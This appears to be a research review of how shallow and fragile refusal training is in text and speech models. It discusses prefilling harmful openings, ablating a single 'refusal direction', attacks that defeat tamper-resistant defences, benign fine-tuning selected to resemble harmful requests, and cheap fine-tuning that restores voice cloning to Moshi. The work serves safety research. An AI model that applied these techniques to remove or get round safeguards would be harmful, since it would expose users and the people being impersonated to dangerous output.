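Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its opening tokens. The probability of the rest, given that opening, stays close to what it was in the base model, so the model may continue with harmful content if something gets it past the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

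Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates.

This study includes base models, so we can roughly estimate the recovered share. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, compared with 68.6% for the base model, so R = (88.9 − 1.5) / (68.6 − 1.5) ≈ 1.3. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers more often than the base model Meta had started from, presumably because a base model often fails to answer any question, harmful or not. This result illustrates the weakness in the hidden-ability view.

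Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain how the shortcut arises. In next-token training, a model learns little from a token to which it already gives a high probability. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can easily predict the rest, so most of the learning happens at the start. Their proof assumes the model becomes nearly certain of each later token. In the Llama models they measured, the probability rose steeply after the opening but leveled off at around a half, so the proof describes an idealized version of the effect.

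They also found that a short harmful phrase placed in the middle of a long refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful. These models tend to continue in whatever direction the text so far has set, so the opening matters only because it usually sets that direction.

### One direction in the activations

A second explanation looks inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

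r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Removing r from a model made it stop refusing, and adding extra r made it refuse harmless requests, as expected if refusal depends on r. Both effects appeared in all 13 open chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With r added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

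Removing the direction from the weights raised Qwen 7B's harmful-answer rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. It had little effect on the model's other abilities and required no harmful answers as training data. Llama-2 7B's rate reached only 22.6% with Meta's standard safety instructions at the start of the conversation, but 79.9% without them, so written instructions can evidently restore part of the direction's effect. They offer little protection for an openly released model, because whoever runs it also writes its instructions.

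Work from 2025, summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found that whole families of directions control refusal, rather than just one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, tasks the model cannot do, or questions too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Removing the safety direction eliminated safety refusals but left about 30% to 50% of the others.

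Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found a similar distinction in two small models. A single direction controlled safety refusals about as well as several did, but even five were not enough to capture refusal in general. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, offer a reason why different directions can have the same effect. They derived refusal vectors by three methods, and although the vectors were rather different, the connections they acted through inside the network overlapped by roughly 90%.

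So the title of the 2024 paper oversimplified refusal, but it is still a roughly accurate warning, because a person who wants to switch off safety refusals needs only one direction that works.

Cao and colleagues recently tested what fine-tuning leaves behind in chat models. They trained a probe on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that now answered 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused.

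These models still registered that a request was harmful and had largely stopped acting on it. Cao and colleagues are careful to add that their probe measures what the activations contain and not what the model uses. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by erasing the distinction they depend on. (They cite a 2026 study by Roh and colleagues that found the same split in audio models.)

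### Attempts to make it last

If safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, the obvious remedy is to extend it to later tokens. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model stayed high well into the answer. Given five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its safety also held up better under fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it.

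Later methods go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a score of 9.0 on its scale for suppressing harmful text between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that they diverge greatly from the base model throughout the answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before committing to a response, and training has its effect mainly around that decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses a signal already present in the model. Marker tokens inserted partway through an answer reveal the model's assessment of harm, and the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

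These results address the complaint about the first few tokens, but safety training can be deep without being durable. The method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) produced models that could resist the removal of a refusal direction, but fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the safety behavior, even when all 400 were harmless. When at least a fifth were harmful, every fine-tuned model scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

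Tamper-resistant training aims at durability directly. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known version, TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. In outline, the developer minimizes

(average harm after a simulated attack) + λ × (loss of ordinary ability)

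where λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. The paper calls TAR the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers tried. Another method, SEAM, sets a trap: it arranges the weights so that training toward harmful answers damages the model's general ability, and the attacker ends up with something useless.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had already shown that conclusions about TAR and a similar method could change with the random seed alone. The paper tests what happens when the attacker keeps training, since the defender fixes the weights at release and the attacker then decides how long to train. The team built six defenses (not including TAR or SEAM) into four models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning well past the start, at three speeds. All 72 defended models finished more harmful than they had been at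 release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. For one model at the fastest setting, all six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One defense did keep harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in several runs the attacker regained harmful answers only by making the model worse at everything else. The attack also used 9,000 harmful examples, far more than the ten that had been enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Making attacks harder has some value, particularly against people with little patience or skill. But surviving an attack of fixed length isn't enough reason to call a model safe to publish.

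Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the defenses TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, by removing refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 13% to 85% for the ordinary model, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. A request counted as answered if any of up to 96 attempts worked, which favors the attacker. TAR fared worse on another set of requests.

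According to the researchers, both methods protect the model's refusals but leave the harmful knowledge in place. People who favor removing knowledge over suppressing it make the same objection, which is why some developers prefer to filter the pre-training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

### What should carry over to speech

Spoken refusals ought to have most of the same weaknesses as written ones, since a refusal is a choice of words whether the model types it or says it. Developers should expect fine-tuning to weaken spoken refusals until tests show otherwise.

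Whether safety training is shallow is harder to judge for voices than for text. The words "I cannot" commit a text model to a refusal, but no single audio token identifies the speaker, because each carries only a little of the voice. Token counts also aren't comparable between text and speech. Moshi runs at 12.5 frames a second, so five frames last 0.4 seconds, barely long enough for a syllable or two. Moshi also has no clear first token, because its audio stream never stops. If voice suppression is shallow, its depth would have to be measured in seconds from when the model starts to speak.

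There is good reason, though, to suspect that training a model to use a preset voice is shallow. The explanation from Lyu and colleagues depends on the model continuing what it has begun, and a speaker's voice stays the same more reliably than almost anything else in a recording. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on replies in a preset voice. After a second or two of each reply, the base model would already predict more of the same voice, so it would learn which voice to use mostly from the start of the reply. A model trained like this would begin in the right voice and continue in it, but if something switched it to the user's voice, the same tendency to continue would keep it there.

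One gap in the argument is that audio tokens are much less predictable than the later words of a refusal, so they keep producing a learning signal throughout the reply. Some of that signal may strengthen the preset voice. The user's voice also recurs throughout a conversation as a competing example, and training may have to counteract it at every turn, perhaps at every moment.

The refusal direction also has only a partial counterpart in speech models. Refusal is a yes-or-no choice, which may be why one direction can control it. A voice varies in pitch, timbre, accent and much else, so one direction could hardly specify a stranger's voice. But the choice between using the preset voice and matching the person speaking is also yes-or-no. If a network makes that choice somewhere, a single direction might control it, with the details of the voice coming from the recording. Cheng and colleagues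 mention earlier work that steered persona and style in text models, so it may be easier to steer a model into a character than into a voice.

An audio version of the token-by-token comparison could settle how deep voice suppression goes. It needs a speech model before and after its safety training. Both versions would hear the same user and then receive the same opening of a reply, once in the user's voice and once, with identical words, in the preset voice. If D_t is the divergence between their predictions t seconds into the reply, the quantity of interest is

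V(t) = D_t(reply in the user's voice) − D_t(reply in the preset voice)

The subtraction matters because post-training also changes wording, pacing and tone, and those changes would raise both terms. Cao and colleagues had the same problem in text, because fine-tuning also weakened a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm. Since the coarse codec layers carry most of the voice, it would make sense to calculate V(t) separately for those layers.

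If the curve starts high and falls to almost nothing within a second or two, voice suppression would be as shallow as refusal training was in 2024. A curve that stays high would mean the trained model keeps shifting away from the user's voice even after starting to use it. A simpler check would be to let the released model continue from the wrong voice and measure how soon, if ever, its speaker similarity to the preset recovers. Neither test would show how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the copying back, since in text models fine-tuning undid even the deeper training.

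Neither Kyutai's paper on Moshi nor OpenAI's system cards report such a curve, and it is uncertain whether any other lab has made one. Chen and colleagues came closest. They found that supervised examples shift token probabilities throughout a spoken answer, which is some evidence against shallowness, but they did not separate voice from everything else.

In Kyutai's test of Moshi, the rate of apparent slips into the wrong voice was 1.3%, and it did not rise as the conversations went on. It should have risen if Moshi stayed in the wrong voice after each slip. Either Moshi usually returned to the right voice, or many of the apparent slips were errors by the speaker-recognition model.

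## Whether refusals survive fine-tuning in audio models

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in audio models, as it can in text models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models that accept speech: Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. After fine-tuning on only harmless spoken questions, one version of Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 87.12% of harmful requests, up from 4.62%.

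That version was trained on the questions most similar in meaning to harmful requests. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, Kimi-Audio reached only 5.38%. The study's implications for audio models in general depend largely on what explains this gap.

### Training on trivia

The main training set was SD-QA, in which native speakers from 11 English-speaking regions ask 6,083 factual questions, such as what language people speak in Monaco. Roh and colleagues froze each model's audio encoder and trained only the language model, using LoRA.

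The test used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 939 from SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of harms, including misinformation and discrimination. Google's text-to-speech program read the requests aloud, and a classifier labeled each written answer as harmful or harmless. Before fine-tuning, the harmful-answer rates on AdvBench were 7.69% for Audio Flamingo 3, 4.62% for Kimi-Audio and 0.19% (one request) for Qwen2.5-Omni. On SafetyBench, the rates were 11.71%, 14.16% and 3.41%, respectively.

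*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) independently supports Qwen2.5-Omni's very low starting rate, reporting 0.19% for AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and between 0.13% and 0.38% in emotional ones.

Roh and colleagues suspected that a harmless recording does more damage if the model represents it much as it represents harmful requests. For each harmless recording i, they therefore computed the distance to the nearest harmful recording j:

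d(i) = min_j (1 − e_i · e_j)

Here e_i and e_j are embeddings of the two recordings, scaled to length 1. The researchers ranked the harmless recordings by d, trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%, and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size.

Two recordings can be close in what the speakers say or in how they sound, and the kind of closeness measured depends on the embedding. The researchers measured closeness in meaning by transcribing the recordings and comparing only the transcripts. They measured closeness in sound with WavLM, a speech model whose embeddings emphasize the speaker's identity, intonation and recording conditions. The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, gave a mixture of both. The researchers also ranked the recordings with each model's own encoder. They trained on the audio regardless of which measure they used to pick the questions.

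These are the AdvBench rates after training on a quarter of SD-QA:

| Model | Before | Random | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Closest in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 33.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 2.88% | 21.35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% |

The models kept most of their accuracy on spoken reasoning problems, so they had not simply broken down. Roh and colleagues tested one damaged version of each model. Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5% to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose slightly. The Kimi-Audio version they tested had a harmful-answer rate of 65.58%, so the results don't cover the worst case.

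### How typical the worst case is

A business that fine-tunes a model on its own recordings would not rank them by closeness to harmful requests, so the random selections are a better guide to what would happen by accident. They caused less damage, but damage was still common. Eight of the nine random runs raised the AdvBench rate, to between 5% and 33%, and seven raised the SafetyBench rate. The steadiest result in the study was for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose SafetyBench rate rose from 3.41% to between 19% and 22% with all three amounts of random data.

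In the worst case, a fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio answered 87.12% of the AdvBench requests but only 26.30% of the SafetyBench ones, up from 14.16%. For another version, the share of requests answered rose by 67 points on AdvBench and by about one point on SafetyBench. Fine-tuning evidently did not remove refusals for every kind of request. Many AdvBench requests are short commands for instructions or scripts, so the training may have removed refusals mainly for that kind.

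The results also jump around as the amount of data changes. Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rates show this best:

| Selection | 25% of SD-QA | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.38% | 2.88% | 32.69% |
| Closest by its own encoder | 58.08% | 30.00% | 34.62% |
| Closest in meaning | 87.12% | 27.50% | 16.92% |
| Closest in sound | 34.62% | 1.54% | 19.23% |
| Closest in the mixture | 33.08% | 7.31% | 4.68% |

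Using more of the ranked data adds training but also includes questions farther from the harmful ones, so a steady rise was not certain. That cannot explain why random data had almost no effect at 50% and a large effect at 75%. The last column is also odd because its rates range from 4.68% to 34.62%, even though any two selections of 75% must share at least two-thirds of their recordings.

Chance in training could account for much of this, and Roh and colleagues report no repeated runs. In their study of fine-tuning text models on harmless data, Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds. The rates differed between runs by a median of 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. If audio models vary as much, a difference of 5 or 10 points between two ways of selecting data could easily be due to chance. The 82-point gap between Kimi-Audio's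 results with random and closest-in-meaning data is too large to dismiss as chance.

However, that result changed sharply when Roh and colleagues added background noise to the closest-in-meaning questions and trained Kimi-Audio again. Its AdvBench rate was 87.12% without the noise, 18.46% with traffic noise and 0.96% with café noise, which was below its rate before fine-tuning. They suggest that café chatter makes the recordings sound less like the single-voice harmful requests, but they call the test exploratory. The 87.12% may also have depended on particulars of one training run, which repeating the original run a few times would test.

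### Why harmless recordings can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on a question-and-answer dataset trains the model to answer at once in every example, with no examples of declining. This can be enough to weaken refusals in text models, where safety training has much of its effect on the opening words of a response.

Roh and colleagues argue that audio adds a further weakness. These models learned to refuse mainly from text, and they extend those refusals to speech with little safety training on actual recordings. If a trivia question produces vectors close to those of a harmful request, training the model to answer the question also makes it more willing to answer the request, and no other training example counteracts this effect.

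Closeness inside an encoder has little to do with topic. One of the closest harmless questions was about the date of the polio vaccine, and its nearest harmful neighbor was a request for help hacking into a corporate network. The question about Monaco was among the farthest. The pairs made more sense when the researchers compared transcripts. A question about which organization the September 11 attackers belonged to was closest to a request about terrorists infiltrating a government agency. The harmless questions found by either method would pass any reasonable content check, so a company that sells audio fine-tuning couldn't prevent this damage by screening what customers upload. This is a problem for the hosted-control view.

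Other work supports the idea that audio models inherit their refusals from text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five audio models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, with 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests. They removed a refusal direction at different points and measured how much this changed each model's tendency to open with a refusal. Removing it had the largest effect in the middle and later layers of the language model and almost none where the audio enters it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech.

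Inherited refusals are not necessarily weak, though. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that leading speech models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Roh and colleagues may still be right that fine-tuning weakens these refusals more easily, but how models perform before fine-tuning doesn't indicate this.

### Three designs and four datasets

The kind of closeness that did the most damage differed among the three models, which Roh and colleagues attribute to the different ways the models pass sound to their language models.

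Kimi-Audio has two encoders, one of which converts the audio into discrete tokens that keep the content but lose much of the speaker's voice. The researchers argue that closeness in meaning matters most for this model because its refusals depend on those tokens. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses Whisper's output through a small projector network. If the projector discards fine acoustic detail, it makes sense that questions close in sound did no harm and even lowered the rate to 2.88%. Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output to its language model almost unchanged, so the sound of a recording can still influence what the model learns from it.

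The explanation fits the results for fine-tuning on a quarter of SD-QA fairly well, but there is only one model of each design, and the models also differ in their original safety training and fine-tuning settings. It fits Audio Flamingo 3 less well when the amount of data changes. That model's highest rate, 32.12%, came from selecting 75% of the data by closeness in meaning, although the paper names the mixture as its main weakness. Selecting data with the model's own encoder did no more damage than selecting at random, and on SafetyBench it did less at every data size.

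The training dataset mattered at least as much as the model's design. MMSU consists of spoken multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. After training on it, Kimi-Audio reached 71.15% on AdvBench, while Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 2% and Audio Flamingo 3 ended slightly below its starting rate. After training on trivia spoken in synthetic accents, Kimi-Audio reached 42.69%, Audio Flamingo 3 reached 25.38% and Qwen2.5-Omni barely changed.

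Roh and colleagues also trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD, a dataset whose answers include written-out reasoning. Neither model's AdvBench rate rose by more than a point, and the SafetyBench rates fell. The researchers think that reasoning gives the model a chance to correct itself, and they give one example in which Qwen2.5-Omni starts to comply and then holds back. They may be right, but MELD also differs from the trivia sets in subject and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

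The results on closeness in sound also have a flaw, because every harmful request had the same synthetic voice. WavLM placed those requests in a tight cluster, well apart from the human speakers of SD-QA, so "closest in sound" may mean little more than "most like Google's text-to-speech voice." In the synthetic-accent data, a question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chili paste, had a distance of 0.000 from a request about insider trading, evidently because both voices were artificial. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Until someone repeats the test with many human voices, we can't safely conclude that the sound of harmless speech affects refusals in general.

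### Training on speech and on text

To find out whether speech itself makes a difference, the researchers trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. These are the AdvBench rates after training on the quarter closest in meaning:

| Model | Before | Trained on recordings | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
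| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

The two models reacted in opposite ways, which Roh and colleagues again attribute to the projector. They argue that in Audio Flamingo 3, it places speech far from the region where the language model learned to refuse typed requests. Training on recordings then disrupts refusals that text training had only weakly established, while training on transcripts does not affect them. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text overlap, so training on transcripts disrupts the same refusals, and more directly than training on recordings does.

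This would explain why transcripts did little harm to Audio Flamingo 3, but not why they made it safer than before. Qwen2.5-Omni's difference of 7 points is small enough to be chance, judging by the variation in text models. Training on transcripts may also have made Audio Flamingo 3 more willing to answer typed harmful requests, but all the test requests were spoken.

### Recognition without refusal

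Roh and colleagues then looked for the refusal direction inside Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. At each of the language model's 28 layers, they averaged the activations for the AdvBench requests that the original model had refused and subtracted the average for those it had answered. They kept that direction fixed and measured how far each fine-tuned version's activations still pointed along it:

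refusal signal = average over all requests of (h · r̂)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the request, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. In both original models the signal rose sharply between layers 20 and 26. After fine-tuning, most of that rise was gone:

| Version | Approximate signal at layer 26 | AdvBench rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.69% |
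| Trained on the closest 25%, as speech | 34 | 20.19% |
| Trained on the closest 75%, as speech | 8 | 32.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.19% |
| Trained on the closest 25%, as speech | 37 | 9.42% |
| Trained on the closest 25%, as text | 42 | 16.35% |

Audio Flamingo 3 kept nearly all of its signal after training on the closest quarter of the data as text, which is consistent with its low rate of harmful answers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned audio models still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Their evidence that the models still recognize these requests is that the encoder is frozen and produces exactly the same vectors as before fine-tuning.

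Freezing the encoder ensures only that the same information reaches the language model. Fine-tuning changed the language model, which is presumably the part that identifies harmful requests. Roh and colleagues did not measure whether it still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues found that the distinction survives harmless fine-tuning in text models, which makes the same conclusion more plausible for audio. Their finding also contradicts Roh and colleagues' further claim that audio models differ from text models because fine-tuning a text model destroys both recognition and refusal.

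The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is unreliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests. The average for answered requests is therefore just that one request, and the direction partly reflects its peculiarities. For Audio Flamingo 3, the researchers had 40 answered requests, which is better but still few.

The signal also predicts behavior poorly. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 88% of it in speech training but still avoided giving harmful answers to nine in ten requests. The paper describes text training as suppressing the signal more deeply, but in the versions trained on a quarter of the data, slightly more of it remained after text training than after speech training. Foo and Lee also found that removing the refusal direction shifted four models' leanings by similar amounts, but turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

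Part of the mismatch may come from how the classifier scores answers. A model that has learned to reply with one short fact could stop refusing without giving a harmful answer, and the classifier would count that reply as harmless. If this happened often, the harmful-answer rate understates how many refusals disappeared.

### Two remedies

If closeness to harmful requests causes the damage, training on the most distant recordings should be safer. It was for Audio Flamingo 3, whose rates fell below their starting values in all twelve combinations of two kinds of distance, three amounts of data and both benchmarks.

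With Kimi-Audio, selecting questions distant in meaning kept the AdvBench rate between 0.19% and 3.27%, but the SafetyBench rate rose from 14.16% to 23.32% at 50% of the data. When questions were selected by distance in sound, the AdvBench rate reached 21.54%.

The remedy mostly failed for Qwen2.5-Omni. Questions distant in meaning still left it with a SafetyBench rate of 17% to 20%, hardly better than random ones. Roh and colleagues suggest that the model's near-perfect initial safety is fragile under any fine-tuning. Two much lower SafetyBench results for questions distant in sound, 6.54% and 1.73%, are probably copying errors. They exactly match the AdvBench figures for the same versions, and no whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests gives either percentage.

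The other remedy needs no change to the training data. The researchers placed an instruction at the start of the conversation telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests:

| Version tested | AdvBench, without → with instruction | SafetyBench, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% → 0.00% | 17.78% → 0.43% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% → 0.00% | 21.41% → 5.86% |
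| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% → 0.58% | 24.92% → 5.92% |

This is a large effect for an instruction of a few sentences, and a well-meaning developer has good reason to use it. The instruction did not bring Qwen2.5-Omni's SafetyBench rate all the way back to the 3.41% measured before fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues say they tested it on the most damaged versions, but their results include a worse version of each model. They did not test it on the Kimi-Audio version that answered 87.12% of requests, for example. They also give no figures on whether the instruction made the models refuse harmless requests.

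The researchers take the instruction's success as a sign that fine-tuning had only suppressed refusal without removing it. The result is consistent with that, but a model can also refuse because it follows instructions well, regardless of how much of its earlier safety training remains. Like any written instruction, this one does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse of open weights.

### From written answers to speech-to-speech models

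The classifier evaluated only the models' text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers trained the module that generates the answer's text but not the one that turns it into speech. The study is therefore evidence about refusals, not about whether fine-tuning would bring back voice cloning.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and there is no controlled equivalent for speech-to-speech models. Nvidia's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) has the closest comparison, which gives safety scores out of 100 on spoken AdvBench requests. Moshi scores 44.2, and PersonaPlex, Nvidia's further-trained version of Moshi, scores 8.1. Freeze-Omni, whose makers kept its language model frozen, scores 97.3.

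We would expect this pattern if refusals depend on the language model and further training weakens them. But different groups ran these tests, and the models differ in many ways besides their training. Nvidia started from a base language model, yet VoiceChat scores 100, so fine-tuning can also give a speech model refusals that its starting model lacked.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier test material by collecting harmful requests in the voices of real people, in five languages, and separating true refusals from answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers 1.1% of the time, but another 9.9% of its answers were safe only because of such misunderstandings. Savoldi and colleagues also checked the documentation of 38 speech models and found a safety evaluation for only 11. Anyone who fine-tunes one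 of the other 27 has no published starting rate for comparison.

To settle the question, researchers could fine-tune many copies of a speech-to-speech model on ordinary spoken conversations, using several random seeds for each dataset and equal amounts of close, distant and random data. The harmful requests should come from many human speakers. Scoring the spoken replies for refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings would show whether refusals had weakened. A harmfulness probe, fitted to the original model and applied unchanged to the copies, would test directly whether they still recognized harmful requests. Researchers would also need to score the base model to calculate a recovered share, which Roh and colleagues' data do not allow. With little extra work, they could use the recordings of the copies' replies to check whether the copies still used their preset voices.

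## Whether voice cloning and personas return after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's fixed voice as well as its refusals. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia fine-tuned Moshi, which speaks in one voice and plays one role, to use whatever voice and role an operator chooses. Nvidia wanted a more flexible product for uses such as customer service and was not testing Moshi's safeguards, but its results are the best public evidence on how easily other voices come back.

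### From one voice to many

PersonaPlex has the same architecture as Moshi, but before the conversation starts, the operator gives it a short recording of the voice it should use and a written description of its role. The recording goes into the stream that normally carries the model's own speech, as if the model had already been talking in that voice. PersonaPlex thus relies on the tendency of base models to continue in the voice they have just heard, much as GPT-4o does with the voice sample in its system message.

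To make the training data, Nvidia had language models write 144,732 conversations and text-to-speech programs turn them into 2,250 hours of audio. About four-fifths of the audio was customer service calls, for example to banks and restaurants, and the rest was questions for a friendly teacher. The programs copied voices from a pool of 26,296 recordings, 2,630 of which Nvidia kept for testing. Training took six hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

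Roy and colleagues then measured the speaker similarity between each sample recording and the speech each model produced after it. PersonaPlex scored 0.57 and Moshi 0.10. Three other voice assistants with fixed voices scored between 0.00 and 0.07, so Moshi's 0.10 is probably close to what two unrelated voices would score.

The role test had 350 questions covering 50 customer service jobs, and GPT-4o graded the answers out of 5. In one job, the model works for a health insurer and has a customer's Social Security number in its instructions. The caller asks it to confirm a number that differs by one digit. Moshi averaged 1.75 over all the questions and PersonaPlex averaged 4.48. Only Google's Gemini did better, at 4.73.

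The extra training doesn't seem to have caused the general decline in performance that sometimes follows attacks on defended text models. Human listeners rated PersonaPlex's conversations 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.11 for Moshi.

### What it cost

Eight processors running for six hours make 48 processor-hours. Scaleway, the cloud company whose machines Kyutai used to train Moshi, lists one H100 processor at €3.40 an hour, so 48 hours would cost about €163. The H100 is faster than the A100, so the same training would probably take less time and cost less than this. Lermen and colleagues needed a similar amount, $200, to remove refusals from a large text model.

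This price covers only the final training run. Roy and colleagues don't report the cost of generating 2,250 hours of speech, any failed attempts or the researchers' salaries. Even so, fine-tuning was clearly far cheaper than building the model, which was originally trained on 1,016 H100s, according to Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi*.

Nvidia has published PersonaPlex's weights, so other people can now use the trained model without paying for training. Its model card, Nvidia's *PersonaPlex*, has shown more than 350,000 downloads in a month.

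### Calculating the recovered share

Roy and colleagues repeated the training with half and a quarter of the data. Their results can be turned into a recovered share, R. Kyutai has not published a speaker-similarity score for Moshi from before it fixed the voice, so the best reference in the paper is PersonaPlex after training on all the data. For the version trained on a quarter of it,

R (voice) = (0.54 − 0.10) / (0.57 − 0.10) = 0.44 / 0.47 ≈ 0.94

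R (role) = (4.20 − 1.75) / (4.48 − 1.75) = 2.45 / 2.73 ≈ 0.90

| Data used | Approximate hours | Speaker similarity | R (voice) | Role score | R (role) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Moshi) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 25% | 560 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 4.20 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1,125 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 4.24 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 2,250 | 0.57 | 1 | 4.48 | 1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in voice copying came from the first quarter of the data, or 560 hours. Roy and colleagues tested nothing smaller, so 50 hours or even 5 might have been enough for most of the gain. They also don't report whether the runs with less data were shorter, so training on a quarter of the data may not have taken a quarter of the compute.

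With this reference, R measures how quickly training approached its final result, not how much of the base model's ability came back. Other references give lower values of R. Nvidia's released version of PersonaPlex, which was trained on better data, scores 0.65, and using that score as the reference gives the quarter-data model an R of 0.80.

Moshi's codec provides another reference point, because the model can't reproduce a voice much better than its codec can. *MiMo-Audio* reports a speaker similarity of 0.74 between English recordings and the same recordings passed through that codec. If that limit also applied to Nvidia's test, R would be 0.69 with a quarter of the data and 0.73 with all of it. The missing base model could hardly have scored above the codec's limit, so PersonaPlex probably recovered at least about 70% of what the base model could do. This estimate is rough because Xiaomi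 and Nvidia tested different recordings and may have used different speaker-recognition models.

The role scores are harder to interpret. Moshi has no input for a role description, so it couldn't tell a caller which insurer it worked for. It also did badly on ordinary assistant questions that needed no role, where GPT-4o gave it 0.77 and PersonaPlex 4.21. Much of the rise in the role score may therefore come from PersonaPlex being better at answering questions, so an R of 0.90 doesn't show that 90% of a suppressed range of characters returned.

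### How Moshi came to have one voice

Kyutai gave Moshi a single voice partly for product reasons and partly for safety. The *Moshi* paper describes giving the assistant "its own consistent voice", and according to the model card, Kyutai trained it to produce only one voice "to avoid impersonation".

For most of its training, Moshi had no fixed voice. Kyutai first pre-trained it on recordings with all the speakers mixed together, then separated the speakers into two streams. It picked one person at random from each recording and put that person's speech in the stream that would later be Moshi's. It then did the same with 2,000 hours of telephone calls from the Fisher collection. Up to this point, the model was learning to speak in the voice of whichever person was chosen.

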